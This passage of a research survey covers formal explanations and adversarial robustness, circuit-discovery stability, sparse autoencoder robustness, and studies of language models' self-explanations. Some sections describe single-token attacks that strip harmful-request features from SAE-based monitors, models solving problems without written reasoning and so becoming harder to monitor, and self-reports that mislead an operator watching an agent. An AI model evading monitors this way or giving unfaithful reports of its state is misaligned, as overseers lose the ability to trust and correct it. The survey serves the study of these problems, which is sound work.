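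A set that hits both {1} and {2,3} must contain 1 and either 2 or 3, so the sufficient sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. In the table, when features 1 and 2 are fixed, only feature 3 can change, and the answer stays yes. Feature 1 alone is not sufficient, because (1,0,0) is still possible and its answer is no. Conversely, a set that hits both {1,2} and {1,3} must contain either 1 or both 2 and 3, which gives the changing sets {1} and {2,3} again.

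Leave-one-out would score both the guarantor and the collateral at zero, as it does with other redundant features. The changing set {2,3} shows that losing both reverses the decision.

If an attacker can make only one change, only the first three rows of the table remain possible, and only the first gives a no. The only changing set is then {1}, so {1} is also the only sufficient set. If the bank prevents tampering with the income field, no single change to the application can turn the approval into a refusal, but two changes still can. To rule out attacks of any size, the bank must protect the fields in {1,2} or {1,3}.

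### Explanations within a distance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, add such a limit to both definitions. Only inputs within a distance ε of the original count:

‖x − v‖ ≤ ε

In the loan example, the distance is the number of changed features and ε is 1. The duality still holds, because the argument for it works for any set of permitted inputs.

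Limiting how much the input may change can make an explanation much more informative. In one of their examples, the answer is yes if x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input is again (1,1,1). Without a limit, a large enough change to any feature alters the answer, so the only sufficient set is {1,2,3}. If the changes may add up to at most 1, the sufficient set is {1}, because with x₁ fixed at 1, the answer changes only if x₂ + x₃ exceeds 4, and it can reach only 3.

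The number of sufficient sets can rise or fall as the distance limit loosens. It rises from one to two in the loan example. Huang and Marques-Silva state that it never falls, but another example in their paper contradicts this. In that example, the answer changes if two features both fall by 0.5 or if either falls by 1. The number of sufficient sets therefore falls from two, {1} and {2}, at a limit of 0.5 per feature to one, {1,2}, at a limit of 1.

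*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) notes that if no adversarial example exists within ε, the only sufficient set is the empty one. This is the best possible result for security because nothing needs protection, but a user learns nothing from it about why the model gave its answer. A distance-restricted explanation shows why the answer withstands nearby changes, which may not be what the user wanted to know.

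### Finding a sufficient set with a robustness checker

A robustness checker is a program that decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. Huang and Marques-Silva show how to turn one into an explanation tool:

1. Hold every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature and ask the checker whether an adversarial example now exists.
3. If it does, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
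4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

The features that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient set. For the loan example, the procedure runs as follows:

| Feature freed | One change allowed | Any number of changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack exists, fix again | attack exists, fix again |
| 2 | no attack, leave free | no attack, leave free |
| 3 | no attack, leave free | attack exists, fix again |
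| Result | {1} | {1,3} |

The result is minimal because freeing more features never rules out an attack that was already possible. If freeing a feature allowed an attack while many others were fixed, it still allows one when fewer are fixed.

The checker must find an adversarial example whenever one exists. A greedy word-swap attack can miss one, and the procedure could then free a feature that matters. When a checker runs out of time, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature fixed, so the explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

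The procedure was tested on 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five input features and 300 ReLU units. Each explanation took five calls to the checker. Earlier exact methods, which set no distance limit, had handled networks of only about 20 units.

The result depends on the order in which the procedure tests the features. If it frees feature 3 before feature 2, the result with unlimited changes is {1,2} instead of {1,3}. Both explanations are correct, but a bank that prefers not to mention guarantors can choose an order that leaves them out.

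A proven explanation can change while the answer stays the same. If the applicant loses the guarantor, the input becomes (1,0,1) and the model's output is still approval. But {1,2} no longer guarantees approval, and {1,3} is now the only sufficient set. This supports Ju and colleagues' objection that a changed explanation with an unchanged label does not prove the explanation method unreliable.

### The cost of a proof

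Each call to the checker can be very slow. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking one set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and that the usual procedure needs one check per feature. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), computing a distance-restricted explanation is about as hard as deciding robustness, apart from the number of features.

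Marques-Silva counters that problems of this class are often manageable in practice. Logic solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. However, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that explanations with proven minimality are difficult to compute beyond networks with tens of nonlinear units or only a few input features.

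Several groups therefore give up some precision to handle larger networks. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, whose outputs are ranges that enclose the original outputs. A set that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. A set that fails on the small network may still be sufficient for the original, so the method checks it again on a slightly larger network.

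*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once instead of testing them one after another. This requires a joint test, because two features can each be irrelevant alone but decisive together, like the guarantor and the collateral. *FAME* computes an upper limit on the damage a group of pixels could do together and frees the group only if that limit is low enough. The method produced explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

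De Palma and coauthors instead changed the definition of an explanation to separate pixels for which the checker found a counterexample from pixels for which it reached no conclusion. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units, the ordinary procedure marked a large part of one image as important because it kept a pixel in the explanation whenever the checker timed out. The pixels with a counterexample covered only a small part of the image and indicated a recognisable change in the digit.

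Anchors and SIS need less computation, but they look for sufficient sets by sampling altered inputs, so they cannot guarantee that a set is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues found that the sets these methods returned were usually not sufficient. A compromise is to require only that the answer stays the same with a stated probability, but Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) show in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* that finding the smallest such set is even harder in general.

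### What the theory does not settle for language models

Research on formal guarantees for Transformers has grown in 2026, but it mostly concerns other properties. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that certain attention patterns in BERT-tiny and GPT-2 small hold when the numbers that represent the tokens shift slightly. The certified shifts are only 3 to 7 percent as large as the shift from replacing a token with its nearest neighbor, so the proofs do not cover any change of wording. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks claims about small circuits and explicitly does not try to verify whole language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates Transformers using simpler machines with a limited number of states, and offers guarantees for a restricted design.

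If the attacker may make only one change, however, applying the theory requires no special checker. A text of 20 words with ten permitted synonyms each has 200 versions with one replacement, and a tester can run them all on any model, including a commercial one. Because only one replacement is allowed, every changing set contains a single word, and there is exactly one sufficient set, which consists of all the words for which some synonym changes the answer. Allowing two replacements adds 19,000 versions, and allowing three adds another 1.14 million.

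Such a test assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, as Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva assume in their proof, so it works best on a deterministic server.

The definitions are also hard to apply to free-text answers, because they depend on whether two answers are the same. If any difference in wording counts as a change, nearly every word of the prompt may end up in the sufficient set. If a second model judges whether two answers mean the same thing, the guarantee covers only that model's judgments, which may be wrong.

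Someone must also decide which changes to allow, and the explanation can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose the bank's website rejects any application with neither a guarantor nor collateral before it reaches the model. Then the input (1,0,0) can never occur, and {1} is sufficient however many of the other features change. For text, a list of permitted synonyms restricts the changes in the same way, and the guarantee does not cover words outside the list. The theory also treats the input as a fixed list of features. Inserting a new sentence does not change any feature on that list, so the guarantee does not cover that attack.

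A sufficient set is specific to one input, and no amount of computation extends it to all inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that trying to certify a classifier as robust everywhere is futile. If a model takes numbers as inputs and can give two answers, a border separates the inputs that get different answers, and any input close enough to that border has an adversarial example nearby.

### Importance scores as a guide to attacks

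When exact sets are infeasible to compute, importance scores can serve as a rough guide to them, as leave-one-out scores do in TextFooler. In Ignatiev and colleagues' 2020 experiments, features with high SHAP scores also tended to appear in changing sets, which suggests why this works.

Explanations are an imperfect guide for an attacker, and how useful they are depends on the method. In the loan example, leave-one-out scores the three features 1, 0 and 0, with the zeros going to the guarantor and the collateral, so an attacker who relied on it would never try removing those two together. SHAP, if it treats missing features as zeros, gives 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, which shows that all three features matter but not which combinations an attacker would have to remove.

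Some explanations are attacks in all but purpose. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change to the input would have led to a different answer. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that both can come from the same calculation, which looks for an x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), desired answer)

The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the answer towards the desired one, and λ sets the balance between them. Both a rejected applicant and a fraudster can use the result to learn what to change. The paper also warns that explanations may reveal enough about a model to help someone attack it.

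### Robust training and cleaner gradients

Training a model to resist attacks can also improve its gradient explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva describe work from 2018 in which Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised large input gradients during training to try to improve both the explanations and the model's resistance to adversarial examples made for other models.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered a partial explanation for image classifiers. Robustly trained models tend to have gradient maps that look more like the object in the picture. For a linear classifier with score w · x, the gradient is w everywhere, and the distance from an input to the border between two answers is

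|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the input and the gradient. For images of equal length ‖x‖, a greater distance to the border therefore means that the gradient lines up more closely with the image. Neural networks are not linear, and Etmann and colleagues found that this weakens the relationship.

A gradient map that resembles the picture is easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful. It is also unclear what the result implies for text, since attribution methods reduce each word's gradient to a single score, which cannot resemble the word. A more direct test for language models would compare how much typos change the word scores before and after adversarial training.

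## Do explanations of a model's internals hold across inputs?

Explanations of a model's internals can be unstable, as word scores can. The circuit that researchers find for a task can change when they draw new prompts, reword them or use a different search method. Changing a single token can replace most of the features that a sparse autoencoder detects. Some of this instability is noise in the methods, but part of the change in circuits seems to be real, because models process some prompts differently even though researchers had grouped them into one task. The evidence comes from models of at most 9 billion parameters, and much of it from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million.

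### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit search treats the model as a network of components, mainly attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each token separately). Each component adds its output to the token's residual stream, a list of numbers that later components take as input. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between components.

The researcher chooses a behaviour and writes pairs of prompts. The most popular test is naming the recipient in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". A corrupted version of the prompt calls for a different answer. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but gives one connection, e, the value it would have had on the corrupted one:

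score(e) = output with e corrupted − output with e intact

The output can be the lead of the right name's logit over the wrong one's. The researcher averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects. To test the resulting circuit, they hold everything outside it at its corrupted value and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = change in the circuit's output / change in the full model's output

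Both changes are from the corrupted prompt to the original one, and a value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full effect.

Scoring connections one at a time takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once by multiplying the change in each connection's value between two prompts by a gradient. EAP-IG, the version in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path between the two prompts.

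### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. Researchers want each connection's average score over all prompts of a certain kind, but they can only estimate it from a sample of those prompts. If the estimate is reliable, another sample should give much the same circuit.

They tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One task was naming the recipient. In the others, the model had to choose a verb that agreed with a noun, or complete a year so that it came after the one in the prompt. To imitate new samples, they drew prompts at random from the dataset 100 times, allowing repeats. A sample of this kind leaves out about 37 percent of the original prompts on average. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index:

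overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or 0.56.

| What changed | Mean overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

Paraphrasing the prompts appears to change a circuit less than resampling them does, but the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb prompts, so the averages cover different tasks and aren't strictly comparable. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8, and the average here is well below that.

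They also calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was often close to half its mean, while the standard deviation of its EAP score often exceeded the mean EAP score. A connection's importance therefore depends on the prompt, and the approximation adds more variation.

The search settings mattered even more. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the researchers compared the circuits found by seven variants of the search with a typical circuit. On the year task, one variant's circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical one, and on the recipient task the lowest overlap was 0.071. However, the recipient circuits had only 3 to 12 parts and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Because they explained little of the model's behaviour, their low overlap is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would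 be.

### Noise in the method

A circuit can be unstable because the method is noisy, because the model has several mechanisms for the same prompt, or because the task label covers prompts that the model processes differently. If the method is noisy, better scoring or more prompts should make the circuits agree. If the model has several mechanisms, quite different circuits should each work on the same prompts, however much data the researcher has. If the label is too broad, circuits should agree within one kind of prompt and differ between kinds.

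*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tested how EAP-IG scores connections. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a connection's value, as if the value changed steadily between the two prompts. Suppose the value rises by 0.9 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second half, where the gradient is 5. The actual contribution is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, but EAP-IG gives 3 × 1 = 3. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step and gets 1.4.

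When each method was run on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples more than EAP-IG's, or about as much, in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. At least some of the variation between samples therefore came from the method used to find the circuits. Another way to reduce this variation is to combine the results of many searches, as CIRCUS and Certified Circuits do.

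The choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Some of the most alarming results come from the faithfulness formula, which divides the change in the circuit's output by the change in the full model's output. If the circuit's output changes by 0.21 and the full model's by 0.01, faithfulness is 21. If the changes are 1.00 and 0.80, the gap is still 0.20, but faithfulness is 1.25. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values for individual prompts usually arose because the full model's change was close to zero.

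### Different prompts, different circuits

Some differences remained even with better scoring. Wu and colleagues also searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts followed several sentence templates, and the circuits fell into two groups depending on the template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M. This pattern is consistent with the task label being too broad, so that it groups together prompts the model processes differently.

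This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, but Méloux and colleagues built each circuit from scores averaged over a whole dataset. Averaging may blend the circuits for several templates into one that changes little when the wording changes. The two teams also used different paraphrases.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging. Their method traces why each attention head attends to a particular token in a single run, without a corrupted prompt. The circuits for the recipient task again formed clusters. In GPT-2 they depended strongly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller differences in wording. When the researchers repeated the task in four languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but the information passing between them often differed by language.

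A standard search can't reveal such differences because it always returns a single circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as the score of each task's own circuit. Almost all its connections came from the two separate circuits. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

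They then varied the complexity, grammar or subject matter of four tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Naming the recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
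| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's inputs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a circuit that works on the other's inputs may contain the other circuit.

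The overlap between two circuits' connections was a poor guide to whether the circuits were interchangeable. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways, 0.55 for pairs that worked only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that worked neither way.

Prompts grouped under one task label can differ in how accurately the model answers them, as well as in the circuits it uses. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 recipient prompts with eight different objects, such as "a drink" and "the keys", which earlier research had treated as interchangeable. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and 19 of the other 255, so its accuracy was about 85 percentage points lower with that phrase.

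The model may have continued many of these prompts with a thing instead of a person, as in "the keys to the car". The scoring accepted only the expected name, so it would count these continuations as failures. A circuit averaged over all 300 prompts would then mix cases where the model predicts a recipient with cases where it does something else.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would make "one circuit per task" true by definition but wouldn't help predict which circuit a new prompt will engage. They describe a circuit from one prompt that was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular verbs on another prompt.

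### Several circuits for the same prompts

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make the strongest case that one model has several mechanisms for the same prompts. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could name the recipient when every connection outside it was set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Both circuits always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

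This shows that the network contains more than one subnetwork that can do the task, but it is weaker evidence that the intact model uses them all. When the researchers removed the first circuit, accuracy dropped to 46 percent, no better than guessing between two names, even though almost all of the second circuit and the rest of the model remained. The second circuit may depend on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it may work only when everything else is turned off.

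The test is also lenient, since the circuit only has to rank one name above another. The researchers found a circuit with only three connections that passed, and they could find good replacements after removing any one of the three. With 32,500 connections to choose from, a search may find combinations that pass such a test without producing that ranking in the intact model.

### Parts that appear in every circuit

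A circuit that stays the same across prompts can still be uninformative, like an explanation that always highlights the first word. Li and Subramani identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, made up of the highest-scoring tenth of the model's parts. They then measured what share of each circuit's parts appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. They did this for whole components and for individual neurons within the MLP blocks.

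| Unit | Median share that recurs | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The last column compares the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost by removing another task's. Circuits of whole components recurred reliably, but removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks that probably do general work. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks but differed from prompt to prompt. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which the researchers tested only on Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neuron circuits.

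These results are compatible with the almost separate circuits that Wu and colleagues found for different templates, because Wu and colleagues counted connections, while Li and Subramani counted components. A model can use the same components for two prompts but pass different information between those components, as in the comparison of languages.

### Do consistent circuits go with generalisation?

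Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses instability as information about the model. If a model has learned a general rule, it should apply the same circuit to every version of a task. Sun keeps the score of every connection instead of selecting the strongest:

c(e) = average change in performance after removing connection e

Sun divides the task into subtasks, ranks the connections by c(e) for each subtask, and correlates the rankings. A model is stable to degree ε if the average correlation between subtasks is above ε for every chosen way of dividing the task.

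In the first experiment, Gemma 2 2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. The rankings fell into about five groups, such as sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number. In some cases, swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percent, and the model tended to do better when the first number was longer. A model that understood that order makes no difference in addition should treat both groups alike.

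Sun tested Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the result, but the model used different circuits and its performance fell by 40 percent. The model also used different circuits when Sun added brackets to expressions with "and", though its performance was steadier. Sun considers the change in circuits appropriate for these expressions because brackets can change the result: "(not False) and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true.

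Sun doesn't claim that more stability is always better. How much is good depends on which subtasks should share a method, and someone has to decide that in advance for the measure to predict anything. The correlation also weights all of Gemma's 79,000 connections equally, including the many that barely affect the answer.

In a third test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy and stability. Because Sun split these questions at random, the result shows that scores were steadier between samples, but it doesn't show that the models used one method across different kinds of question.

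The three experiments show that stable circuits and good performance sometimes occur together, not that one causes the other. Circuits can also be consistent before the model can do the task. When Li and Subramani followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training, its circuits reused the most components early on, and fewer later. Accuracy was close to chance for most of that time.

### Attention heads in retrained models

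Even a reliable circuit may apply to only one trained copy of a model. Retraining can change what individual attention heads do, as well as word scores. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 model designs, with 7 to 124 million parameters, from scratch. They trained 50 copies of most designs and five of each of the largest, changing only the random seed between copies.

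For each head, they recorded how much attention every token paid to each earlier token in 100 prompts. They then looked for the most similar head in the same layer of another copy:

stability of a head = average, over the other copies, of its similarity to its best match

Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The score may exaggerate this dip because middle-layer heads are more distinct. Heads in early and late layers tend to resemble one another, so almost any of them has a close match in another copy.

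The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Different copies may therefore form similar internal representations even when their heads differ. However, the researchers used different similarity measures for the residual stream and the heads, so the size of the difference in stability is uncertain.

Training with the AdamW optimiser, which also keeps the weights small, made attention heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Many larger models are already trained with it. Nobody in these studies retrained a model with billions of parameters, so the results don't show whether a circuit from one copy of such a model would also appear in another.

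### What a sparse autoencoder reports

A sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on a chosen task. It takes the model's activations h at one layer and computes

features = φ(W h + b)

where W and b are learned numbers and φ sets most of the results to zero. A second calculation tries to rebuild h from the few features that remain. One widely used version for GPT-2 small turns 768 activations into 24,576 possible features. Another language model typically writes a label for each feature after reading passages that activate it strongly.

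Setting most features to zero makes the result readable, but it can make small changes look large. Suppose φ keeps only the two highest values, and the top three are 3.10, 2.01 and 2.00. If the third rises by 0.02, it replaces the second, and a different label appears even though the activations have barely changed. Similarly, when two tokens are nearly tied, a small change can alter a model's answer.

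*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* measured how far an attacker could change this reading by replacing or adding one token. The attacker had four possible aims:

- make the active features as different as possible from the original ones
- make them resemble those of an unrelated text
- switch off a text's strongest features or switch on its weakest
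- switch individual features to match an unrelated text

The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews, and short texts about art or science. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B on harmful requests, where an attack using one token left only 20 to 30 percent of the original features active. When the attack aimed to imitate an unrelated text, the overlap with that text's features nearly doubled. The attack could switch more than 60 percent of the features it targeted individually, and about 90 percent when the aim was to switch them off. It consistently failed to switch on the weakest features, many of which probably never activate for any text. Results for the other models and datasets were similar.

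These figures are averages over every position in the text where the attacker might make the change, so an attacker who chose the best position would do at least as well.

Ordinary rewording changed the features less than a deliberate attack did. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, 66 to 73 percent of the features stayed the same on average, and none of the individually selected features switched. The overall set of features was therefore unstable even without an attack, but individual features were much more stable under synonym replacement than under a deliberate search.

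It is harder to tell how much of the change was an error. The attacker's token didn't have to be a synonym, and replacing one word in a headline of five to ten tokens can change its meaning, so some features should change too. The researchers also checked the model itself by training simple classifiers on its activations to recognise broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, these classifiers missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before. The activations therefore still encoded the broad properties, but the test could not detect finer changes. Dividing the change in the features by the change in the activations, as Agarwal and colleagues do for attributions, would more clearly separate errors in the features from changes in the model's activations.

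The result still matters for anyone monitoring a model through its features, because a harmful request can remain recognisable in the activations while most of the features that would have identified it disappear from the list.

### A convincing label on the wrong cause

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that distinguished GPT-2's failures from its successes. The feature that best separated the two was about 56 times as active on failed prompts and was labeled "cryptographic keys". This suggests, but does not prove, that the model confused door keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names.

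Three checks failed to support this explanation. When the researchers removed the feature from the activations, the model got two of the 45 "keys" prompts right instead of three. A simple classifier predicted failures just as well from the 768 original activations as from the 100 best features. Finally, the researchers generated the prompts again with five random seeds. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75 and 93 percent, but "cryptographic keys" was the top feature in only one of the five sets.

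## Are a model's own explanations of its answers stable?

A model's explanations of its answers can change when only irrelevant text in the context changes, and models rarely find the smallest edit that would change their answers. The explanations still contain some information, because other models predict a model's answers to related questions better after reading them. In tests with people, the participants' predictions barely improved, but their confidence rose sharply.

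### Another output of the same model

A model's explanation of its answer is another output of the same model, so anything that can change the answer can also change the explanation. The model has no separate record of its reasons that could keep the explanation stable.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that asking for an explanation may affect the answer, so a model may compute the same answer differently when asked to explain it. The paper also argues against judging faithfulness from a single run, because the explanation can change when the same prompt runs again.

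A chain of thought is more likely to explain an answer if it comes first, because the answer then depends on it, but models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without written working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, links this ability to better pretraining.

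### An impossible task and a tool that does nothing

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether a model's reports about itself stay the same when only the description of its situation changes, a property called semantic invariance. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. Nobody told the models that the task was impossible.

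With every action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate that state's "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider uses these terms only to describe the models' outputs and does not claim that the models feel anything.

In the treatment runs, the models could also call a tool that supposedly returned their "internal processing state" to baseline and was recommended for "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control runs, a neutral tool reported that the system was working normally. Neither tool affected the task, so the situation stayed equally hopeless throughout. Each model completed ten runs in each condition at temperature zero.

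Szeider compared the rating that accompanied each use of a tool with the rating at the next action:

change = rating at the next action − rating when calling the tool

The average change after the reset tool was −1.17 points across the four models. The last column below estimates how much of the change came from the reset tool's framing, after allowing for the effect of using any tool. This estimate comes from a separate statistical model, so it differs slightly from the gap between the other two columns.

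| Model | Reset tool | Neutral tool | Effect of framing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.27 (−0.62 to 0.08) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.42 (−1.79 to −1.05) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.24 (−2.35 to −0.13) |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −0.77 (−1.54 to 0.00) |

Szeider concludes that all four models fail the test, but the evidence for GPT-5.1 is weak because the effect of framing could be zero. GPT-5.1's average rating was only 2.08 when it called the reset tool, so the rating could not fall much further.

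The models chose when to call the tools, which complicates the comparison. The reset tool's description recommends using it at moments of strain, and ratings from such moments would probably fall afterwards even without a reset. The neutral tool doesn't fully control for this, because its description gives models no reason to call it when their ratings are high.

The trend over whole runs is better evidence, because Szeider chose which tool each run contained. Grok 4's average rating rose by 2.78 points between the first ten actions and those after the fortieth in the control runs, but by 1.26 in the runs with the reset tool. GPT-5.1's rose by 1.74 and 0.47 points, respectively. Gemini's two figures were close, at 0.75 and 0.62.

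Most of the effect seems to come from the tool's description. When Szeider kept the description but made the returned message neutral, ratings fell by an average of 1.29 points, about as much as with the full treatment. With a neutral description and the original message, ratings fell less for Claude and Grok, about as much for Gemini, and not at all for GPT-5.1.

In another set of runs, the models were explicitly told to rate only whether their submissions were succeeding and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic. Grok's ratings still fell by 1.12 points after a reset, and Gemini's fell by at least as much as before. Claude never used the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a comparison. The errors are clearest in these runs because a rating of task progress should not improve while every submission is still failing, whereas "aversiveness"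 has no agreed correct value.

### Two readings of the result

Szeider offers two interpretations. The reports may be unfaithful, meaning that the model produced ratings that suited the tool's description although nothing relevant had changed inside it. Alternatively, the description may have changed the model's processing, and the ratings may have reflected that change accurately. Szeider compares the second case to a patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain, which can be a true report.

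Ratings alone can't distinguish the two cases, and attributions have the same problem. Comparing the model's activations before and after a reset might help, but a change in the activations would not prove that the rating reflected that change.

In either case, the ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going. An operator who used them to monitor the agent would see an apparent improvement when nothing had changed. Szeider suggests a similar check for other self-reports. To test statements of confidence, for example, one could add a tool that returns "calibration complete" but does nothing, and see whether the model reports more confidence.

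In the experiment, the models had to report on a supposed state with every action. They weren't asked to explain answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's stated reason for an answer would change under similar framing.

### Asking for the smallest edit that changes the answer

A model can also explain an answer by describing what would have changed it. If it predicts a high risk of heart disease for a patient, a doctor can ask which changes to the patient's details would make it predict a low risk. The reply is a self-generated counterfactual. Unlike most self-explanations, it can be checked by giving the edited case to the same model in a new conversation. The edit is valid if the answer changes, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it.

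Asking a model for the smallest edit that would change its answer means asking it to find its own adversarial example. In the logical theory, the edited features would have to contain a changing set. Attack programs such as TextFooler find such edits by running the model on many candidates. Without such a tool, a model explaining its own answer has to predict how it would respond to each candidate.

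Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. To know the true smallest edit, they used three tasks with so few possible inputs that they could collect the model's answer to every one:

- whether a person earns over $50,000, given age and education (1,920 inputs)
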